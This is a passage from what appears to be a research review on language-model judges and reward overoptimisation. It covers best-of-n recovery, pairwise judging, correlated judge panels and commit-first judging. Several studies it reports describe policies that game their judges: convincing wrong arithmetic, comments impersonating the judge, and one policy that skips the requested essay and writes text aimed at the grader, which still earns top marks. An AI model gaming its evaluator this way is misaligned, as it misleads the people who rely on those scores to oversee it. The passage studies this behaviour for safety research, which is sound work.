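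Landesberg uses reference scores stored in an earlier project's data and doesn't say who or what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes that project, which has the same five sources of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 produced the reference scores there, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. The documentation of *CJE*, the paper's software package, calls the Arena test "a model-reference study, not human validation".

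If these are the same labels, the 2026 paper compares GPT-5 with itself, since both papers name the same version of the model. A correlation of 0.47 would then be strangely low. The later GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 on a sample of 500 prompts, and in a small appendix test GPT-5 itself had a recovery of 79.8% when it scored answers separately.

One possible explanation is that the main judge scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, whose scores the earlier project had collected for every answer. In another appendix test, GPT-4.1-nano's correlations with GPT-5.2 were 0.49 globally and 0.29 within prompts, very close to the main result. This is a guess, and the paper explicitly names GPT-5 as the judge. The variance split would be the same either way, but the 21% might describe a much weaker judge than GPT-5.

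The reference scores also contain random noise, because GPT-5 produced them at a setting that makes its output vary from run to run. The answer with the highest score may therefore not be the best of the four, and even a perfect judge of quality would recover less than 100%. If noise made up half of the within-prompt variance in the reference scores, such a judge would have a within-prompt correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, and would recover 71% under the normal model. The real share of noise is unknown because Landesberg and Narayan did not score any answer twice.

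### Why breaking ties is not enough

The judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave the same score to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scored 16% of pairs as ties. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the judge's top score, so chance played a part in nearly every choice. When the judge did prefer one answer of a pair, the reference agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers the agreement rate to 55.2%.

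A coarse scale explains only part of this. In Landesberg's calculation with a fixed amount of noise, going from a continuous scale to 20 values lowers recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%. A judge that used 20 values equally often and at random would tie on 5% of pairs. Most of the ties arise because the judge uses the same few scores for all the answers to a prompt. Landesberg also sorted the judge's scores into 20 bins, found almost no change, and concluded that coarse scoring does not fully explain the problem. That test is weak evidence, because the scores already took only about 20 values.

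Developers often *calibrate* a judge by fitting a curve that converts its scores into expected reference scores. A curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order and leaves tied answers tied. Across five judges, calibration of this kind raised global correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged. Adding answer length to the calibration broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points. But agreement with the reference about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points, which means many of the new preferences were wrong.

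Scoring every answer five times and averaging the results also improved accuracy only modestly, from 48.4% to 51.4% on 500 prompts, although it cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%.

Another option is to send the doubtful prompts to the reference. The gap between the judge's top two scores cannot identify them, since it is nearly always zero. Landesberg had more success by asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score. When a quarter of the 500 prompts could be sent to the reference, choosing those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible gain over random selection, compared with 5% when choosing by score gap. The intervals were too narrow, with only 74% coverage, but their relative width was still somewhat informative.

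### Asking the judge to compare two answers

A judge can score each answer separately (*pointwise* judging) or compare two answers and name the better one (*pairwise* judging). Landesberg tried both on the same 7,000 pairs. The pairwise instructions allowed a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable.

| Measure | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
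| Agreement, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores were tied although the reference ranked one answer higher. The pairwise judge chose a winner in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time. Random choices would have been right half the time, so the gain did not come from guessing. The judge's accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference difference was small to 94.1% where it was large.

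Two things make the jump in recovery harder to interpret. The 7,000 pairs include 500 that contain an ordinary answer and a deliberately bad one, which raises the overall figures. And if the pointwise scores did come from GPT-4.1-nano, the comparison changes the judge as well as the method.

The jump also applies to a choice between two answers. For four answers, Landesberg first combined the available pairwise verdicts on 3,741 prompts, ranking answers by their wins. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had verdicts on all six possible pairs. A stricter test then collected all six for every prompt, and pairwise judging did worse:

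| Judge | Prompts | Pointwise recovery | Pairwise recovery, all six pairs | Pairwise recovery, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full set of comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that developers pay for when using a model) as pointwise scoring. The samples are small, especially for GPT-5, and the paper gives no error margins for these figures. Still, these are the only results in which the judge demonstrably could compare every answer with every other.

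Landesberg's explanation is that pairwise judging helps only when the individual verdicts are accurate enough for the task. A single verdict settles a choice between two answers, but the best of four answers has to win three comparisons. If it has an independent 80% chance of winning each one, it wins all three only 51% of the time. Mistakes can also produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

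*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) adds evidence that some verdicts are close to arbitrary. When the judges scored two answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap was only 0.36 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini. Neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other overall. Both still picked winners when asked to compare answers, and on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. Forcing a choice hides the judge's lack of a clear preference from the developer, while allowing ties would reveal it.

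### Other judges and fresh draws from one model

Landesberg repeated the pointwise test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. An appendix compares two cheaper judges with GPT-5.2 as the reference.

| Judge | Reference | Global r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | stored scores | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | stored scores | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
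| GPT-4.1-mini | stored scores | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | stored scores | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | stored scores | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2% |

Global correlation is higher than within-prompt correlation for every judge. In the first six rows, recovery is within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, as the normal model predicts. The exception is GPT-4.1-nano, which did barely better than chance when the normal model predicted a recovery of about 29%. It costs a thirty-fifth as much as GPT-5.2. The paper does not explain the shortfall.

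Results on other datasets are another reason not to use the correlation as a substitute for recovery. On two public sets of 300 prompts each, the within-prompt correlations were almost equal, at 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Recovery was 86.7% on RewardBench 2, which had four candidates per prompt, and 49.5% on HelpSteer2, which had two. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The table behind this advice lists 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery, but the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

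These tests all use ready-made candidates, which in the main benchmark come from several differently configured models. In ordinary best-of-n, the candidates are repeated draws from a single policy and probably differ less. Landesberg tested this case on 24 prompts, drawing four answers to each from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. Global correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main experiment, but recovery was only 2.2%. Top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, or between six and seven correct picks, where chance would give six. This pilot is the closest match to how developers use best-of-n, but 24 prompts are too few to tell whether the judge was useless or merely weak.

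### One selection step with a fixed judge

The experiments cover a single round of selection with a fixed judge. Landesberg trained no policy and left repeated optimisation to future work. Low recovery at n = 4 means selection brings little benefit, which is a different failure from overoptimisation.

A proxy can have high recovery at one value of n and still be overoptimised at a larger one. In Gans's three-answer example, the proxy's recovery falls from 74% at n = 4 to −131% at n = 64. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* finds the same danger in a simplified mathematical model, where drawing more candidates beyond a certain number can increase the error if the judge's reward is far enough from the truth. A developer who plans to select from 64 answers therefore has to measure recovery at n = 64.

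A judge that chooses poorly between answers may still be good enough to compare whole systems, because its errors on individual prompts partly cancel in the average. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, GPT-4.1-nano's raw scores ranked pairs of the five systems correctly 90.9% of the time. Calibration that included answer length raised this to 94.4%.

The averages can go wrong when a system's style of answering changes, even if the prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge on answers from the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model and then applied that calibration to the other systems. The calibrated scores were right on average for three of them but overrated the deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising against a judge also changes how a system answers, so a calibration made beforehand may no longer hold. Landesberg and Narayan recommend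 collecting 50 to 200 new reference labels for each new system and checking whether the average error is still zero. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so they suggest a stricter version that checks each tenth of the score range separately.

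## Judges checked against hidden correct answers

Landesberg's results depend on stored reference scores of uncertain origin. School arithmetic largely avoids this problem because each question has one right answer that few people would dispute. Two studies from 2026 use GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, to test how accurate a judge remains under optimisation when the reference is about as reliable as it can be.

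### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on their own judgements. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and graded them without seeing the correct answers. The training algorithm then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model to favour the accepted ones. A program compared the final answers with a hidden answer key that was not used in any prompt or in training.

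With a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou continued for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

The model solves 93% of the problems when it can work them out. Zhou deliberately lowered its accuracy to 0.2 with a *reasoning-suppressed format*, turning off the model's thinking mode and requiring a short record that listed the final answer before the working. This left many wrong answers for training to act on, without changing the task or the judge.

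The judge had little room to think either. Under its instructions, it had to solve the problem independently but return only a short record, with the score before the explanation, in at most 256 tokens.

A control run shows that the rising pass rate came from the judge's verdicts, not from the training method. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. When the judge's verdicts set the reward instead, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat.

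The wrong answers had become more convincing to the original judge, which accepted 65% of the starting model's and 89% of the trained model's on a subset of 128 problems. The accepted wrong answers were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic, and they were shorter than before, so the judge was not simply rewarding length.

This outcome is common but does not always occur. When Google's Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

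### How accuracy limits the gap

The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on two kinds of mistake. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

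Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.209. On its answers, the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of about 0.036. The gap between judged and true accuracy was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. After training, the gap was 0.735, so about two-thirds of it existed before training. A developer could have found most of the problem by checking a few hundred of the starting model's answers.

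The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer, so it cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so no experiment could contradict this bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment could contradict a version that uses the accuracy before training, but that version assumes that training does not make the policy less accurate.

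| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The gaps are much smaller when accuracy is high, even though the judge may be no better at catching errors. With reasoning allowed, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because only about one answer in six was wrong. Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected can also cancel out, and on the factual questions the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. A developer who sees a gap near zero still needs to check both error rates.

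### Why more judges do not remove a shared blind spot

One possible remedy is to use several different judges. Zhou's panel passed an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted it. These judges came from three companies, whereas the five reward models of Coste and colleagues were all trained on the same labels.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
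|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. In the run shown, it also rejected more than a third of the right ones.

If the judges' mistakes were independent, the panel would let through 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after, the product of the three individual rates. Overlap between their mistakes accounts for much of the failure before training. After training, it adds only eight percentage points because each judge has become so easy to fool on its own.

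Judges' mistakes overlap when the judges react to the same thing, such as how plausible a solution looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of these and 20% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, three judges would all accept 0.5³ = 12.5% of the wrong answers. Here, all three accept (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2 = 26%, because they tend to accept the same ones. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 0.8³ = 51%.

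Zhou proves more generally that when judges respond to a common signal in this way, the panel will accept the wrong answers that every judge is almost certain to accept. This holds under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. Training against the panel also taught the policy to produce more such wrong answers. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a larger Qwen judge not used in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

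Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in a bigger panel, with nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.2 judges, and however many similar judges join, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The reference here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a minority would defend.

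Different judges can also reject the same kinds of correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models either to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know". Strict judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers in the training data. The two models trained on the majority verdicts then refused to name 85% and 95% of these capitals that they had known.

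Choosing more accurate judges may not make a panel more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models that are individually accurate, and also between models from the same developer.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou had more success by changing what a single judge does. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain left the false-positive rate at 0.719. In the *commit-first* version, the judge could still see the answer it was grading but had to write down its own before comparing the two, and it accepted the answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in that test.

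Matching works because a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the one it is grading, the false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate, which was 0.07 here. The false-positive rate will usually be much lower, since two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem seldom agree. This limit can also show whether the answer being graded influenced the judge. The first judge's false-positive rate was 0.719, so it cannot have been comparing the answer with an independent solution of its own. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), explanations sometimes swayed judges that could answer the question correctly themselves.

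Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps, but additional reasoning may also have contributed. The judge's committed answers were right 97% of the time, while the same model got only about 30% of these problems right in the format that suppressed reasoning. It must therefore have had far more room to reason when it committed to an answer first.

A larger test, over all 1,319 problems, hid the answer being graded from the judge. The false-positive rate was about 0.01, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers. Zhou also used these blind verdicts as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, which kept the pass rate from inflating, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

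Committing first fails when the judge can't solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, with hidden unit tests as the reference. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 programs for each task, and the judge picked the best. When the policy was its own judge, committing first raised the gap on the selected programs from 0.588 to 0.637. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first lowered the gap from 0.378 to 0.227, which is still large.

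A stronger judge can fail in the same way. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a best-of-n search on small Python tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The search kept the two best of eight programs in each round as the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from tests that the search could see. A hidden set of tests served as the reference. The table gives the number of programs, out of 96 per run, that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests:

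| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge cited the faulty line as a reason for giving a perfect score. On the second, the judge's own solution was wrong, and in one run the search reproduced its mistake, ending with programs that got exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

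Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, recommends having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests. This costs pennies, but three attempts per task are too few for a confident prediction. For example, Opus solved the interval task only once in three tries, yet committing first worked in both runs.

The method also requires correct answers that can be matched to each other. Two correct answers to an arithmetic problem contain the same number, but two good summaries may share hardly a sentence. When a question has several defensible answers, a judge that commits to one will reject the others.

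### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Zhou's main experiment used the same model as policy and judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separated the two roles. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. The smaller policy trained against seven judges and the larger one against five, giving 12 pairings. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, but no answer key, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was the reward for 150 to 250 steps of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

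In all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, the judge accepted a growing share of the answers to 200 held-out problems. Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04, about one standard error, in any pairing. Accuracy is measured on the answer the policy gives when it always takes the most probable next token. The table shows eight of the pairings.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Share accepted | Accuracy | Steps to onset | Depth |
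|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 26 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 192 | 0.37 |
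| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 90 | 0.41 |

*AUC* measures the judge's quality as the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. *Depth* is how far the false-positive rate has moved from its starting value towards 1, averaged over steps 101 to 150. *Onset* is when the rate has covered half that distance. The onset of 192 steps is an estimate, because three of the four runs in that pairing never reached onset.

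The first row contradicts the version of Zhou's ceiling that uses starting accuracy. Under that version, a policy that starts at 0.33 should have a gap of at most 0.67, but this one ended with a gap of 0.98 because its accuracy collapsed during training.

Wang also trained both policies on the answer key to test whether the recipe could improve them. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge's verdicts caused this policy's lack of improvement. The smaller policy gained 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059). It might not have improved under any reward in so few steps, so its flat results provide little evidence about the judges.

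The accuracy of the training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a developer who watched only those answers would have seen progress. The policy samples these answers with some randomness. In the four of those 11 pairings that Wang checked, training had mostly made the samples less random, so they more often matched the answer to which the policy already gave the highest probability. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the accuracy of the larger policy's random samples rose by 0.23, while the accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 0.035.

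### Judge quality or the gap in ability

Wang mainly asked what determines how quickly and how deeply a policy fools its judge. It could be the difference in ability between the two, or the judge's quality regardless of the policy.

Two comparisons chosen in advance count against the idea that a bigger lead in ability over the policy protects a judge. Wang measured this lead as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one had a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy. Yet onset came sooner with the 3-billion-parameter judge, after 26 steps instead of 90. In the second comparison, onset again came sooner with the judge that had the bigger lead, after 19 steps instead of 37.

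Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The rank correlation between the lead in ability and depth was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. Neither measure correlated clearly with onset.

These results don't establish that the judge's quality matters more than its lead. The interval for the difference between the two correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and the one for onset also touches zero. For a given policy, the lead is the judge's AUC on a log-odds scale minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. They differ only across policies, and there were only two, so adding policies would help separate the measures more than adding judges would. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairings as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

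Wang also did not properly test a judge weaker than its policy, the case that matters most for supervising advanced systems. The one judge smaller than its policy solved nearly as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%) and came from a different model generation.

Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth with the smaller policy also varied by model family, from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2. Fine-tuning can make a judge more accurate but less robust. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a judge to recognise correct answers more accurately, and a policy then learned to exploit it, which had not happened with the original judge. Wang's result about AUC therefore applies only to judges without such fine-tuning.

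Wang next looked for an early warning sign by comparing eight candidate measures on the first eight pairings. The best was the *calibration slope*, which describes how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang recorded this choice in writing, then tested it on three new judges without looking at the results until the end. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly and AUC ordered all three, but the test was inconclusive because random guessing would order all three correctly one time in six. Picking the best of eight measures on eight data points is a form of best-of-n selection, so one would expect the chosen measure to do less well on new judges.

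Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, had more success predicting which flaw a policy exploits first. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each suspicious pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs that showed exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product, although the researchers had planted the patterns in its training data.

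### How far the small-model results carry

Zhou's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without any reasoning. Today's leading models get nearly all of GSM8K right, so by Zhou's formula any gap there would be very small. A gap could still appear on problems that are hard for the policy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, with a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The policy began slightly below the judge's accuracy of 67%. Its accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Training on the answer key instead reached 77%. The flat accuracy Wang found doesn't carry over to stronger policies, which can improve before they start fooling the judge.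 The later decline suggests that a more capable judge can still be fooled.

The policies also deceived their judges in different ways. Wang's policies mostly wrote ordinary wrong solutions, while the Gemini policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Adding a second player that criticised each solution raised peak accuracy by two points and delayed the decline.

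When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the policy fooled it sooner. This fits both of Wang's explanations, because a weaker judge has lower quality and is also further behind the policy.

### Errors in the answer key

Even the reference answers to school arithmetic questions contain mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report that 5% of GSM8K questions are flawed. But in their sample of 300, they removed 26 questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, which comes to 9%. One question mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. They inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong, so they may have missed other mistakes.

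The program that extracts the answers also makes mistakes. Wang's program took the number after a special marker, or the last number in the text if there was no marker. Wang and an AI agent read 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong. The policy was right in 17 of them (5.7%). One solution ended by saying that Bob could shuck 240 oysters in 2 hours, and the program took 2 as the answer.

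A fixed set of bad questions affects accuracy about equally before and after training, so it can't explain why the pass rate rises. Reading errors are more dangerous because optimisation can change how often they occur. Twelve of the 17 reading errors came from pairing the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, where correcting them lowered the measured depth from 0.41 to 0.37. An earlier version of Wang's program accepted only answers with the marker. In two runs where the policy had stopped using the marker, that version measured accuracy at 0.01 and 0.06, while the more lenient version measured no drop from the starting value of 0.33.

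## When the stronger judge is deceived too

An answer key can contain mistakes, but a policy cannot change which answers it counts as correct. Many tasks have no answer key, so the reference is often another language model, and a policy may learn to fool that model along with the proxy. Both scores then rise, as they do when optimisation is working. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale came across such a case while comparing two kinds of judge (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

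### The set-up

The reference was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of user requests in whole numbers from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. Its instructions were to mark down any answer written to trick the judge, because early trial runs had produced such answers.

The proxies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. *Direct* judges learned to give only the score. *Reasoning* judges had at most 8 billion parameters because they take more compute to train and run. They first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning and scores, a step called *distillation*. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a score three points off still earned 0.89. This second stage mostly taught them to finish their verdicts properly, cutting the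 share of malformed ones from 5–10% to under 1%.

Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) were trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With the direct judges, reference scores followed the familiar rise and fall. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their reference scores collapsed. Reference scores generally peaked higher and declined later with a larger judge, but they declined even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against that judge with four strengths of KL penalty, and the decline occurred with all four.

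### High marks for not doing the task

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising along with the proxy score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On the usual reading of a divergence test, these judges were safe to optimise against. Policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still declined on the reference score, though less severely than those trained against the direct judge of the same size.

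Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently avoided the task and wrote text aimed at the judge. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The policy wrote no essay, but the reference gave it 9 out of 9 after writing in its reasoning that the answer contained nothing adversarial. The researchers rewrote the reference's instructions several times, adding rules against this pattern, but the reference still failed to detect it.

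The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. On 250 creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, about level with DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On 500 harder prompts, including software and mathematics problems, it scored 39.1%. The two policies built on Qwen models scored lower.

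The close reading covered only one policy from this part of the experiment, so it is weaker evidence about how the Qwen policies earned their reference scores. It also doesn't show when the Llama policy's real quality began to fall. The slow improvement in the first 700 steps may have been genuine, but the only scores for that period come from the two judges that the policy later deceived.

### Similar agreement, very different policies

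Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the reference on 738 held-out examples. They used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the squared differences between two judges' scores for the same answer with those expected if the scores were paired at random. On the paper's scale, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table also includes several variants the researchers built to find out why the reasoning judges behaved differently.

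| Judge | Agreement | What happened to the reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.72 | overoptimisation |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | kept rising |
| 14B, direct | 87.82 | overoptimisation |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | overoptimisation |
| 4B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | kept rising |
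| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | overoptimisation |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | severe overoptimisation |

A judge's agreement with the reference does not predict whether the policies trained against it will improve. The 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning scored 85.94 on agreement, and the reference score of its policies kept rising. The direct judge with rubrics scored almost four points higher, but the reference score of its policies declined. Differences of a few tenths of a point on 738 examples may be noise, but the 4-billion-parameter judges with and without distillation were less than a point apart and led to opposite results.

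The agreement test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because its examples were ordinary answers from a pool of existing models. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 used a trick that fooled the judges, a sample of 738 would have only a 7% chance of containing at least one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy on a fixed benchmark is no substitute for testing a judge on answers from a policy optimised against it.

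The variants differ in how much of the reference's reasoning the judge could copy:

- **Distillation.** Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the reference's reasoning, behaved like direct judges.
- **Rubrics.** The reference wrote a list of marking criteria for each prompt, and a direct judge used the list in training and in use. This raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but a trained one's only from 87.82 to 89.72.
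- **Effort.** The reference can reason at low, medium or high effort. Judges that imitated these settings wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (125,000), so length may not be the whole explanation.

With pairwise judging, the 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with the reference 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge was again overoptimised, while the one trained against the reasoning judge kept improving according to the reference. That policy scored 90.8% on the benchmark's creative prompts and 86.2% on its hard ones, close to OpenAI's o3 on both, but it too relied on text aimed at the judge. Training took about six times as long as with separate scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers (eight answers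 make 28 pairs).

In story writing, Raychev and colleagues had found that policies trained with direct judges were usually better than those trained with reasoning judges. Their reference gave verdicts without reasoning, so their reasoning judges had no reference reasoning to imitate, like the judges here that were trained without distillation. This may explain why the two studies disagree, although their tasks and training methods also differed.

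### How a closer copy can hide the failure

A better proxy can produce a more misleading test. For example, suppose a policy almost always gives ordinary answers of quality 6. One answer in 1,000 uses trick X, which fools a loose copy of the reference but not the reference itself. One in 100,000 uses trick Y, which fools every judge.

| Answer | True quality | Reference and close copy | Loose copy |
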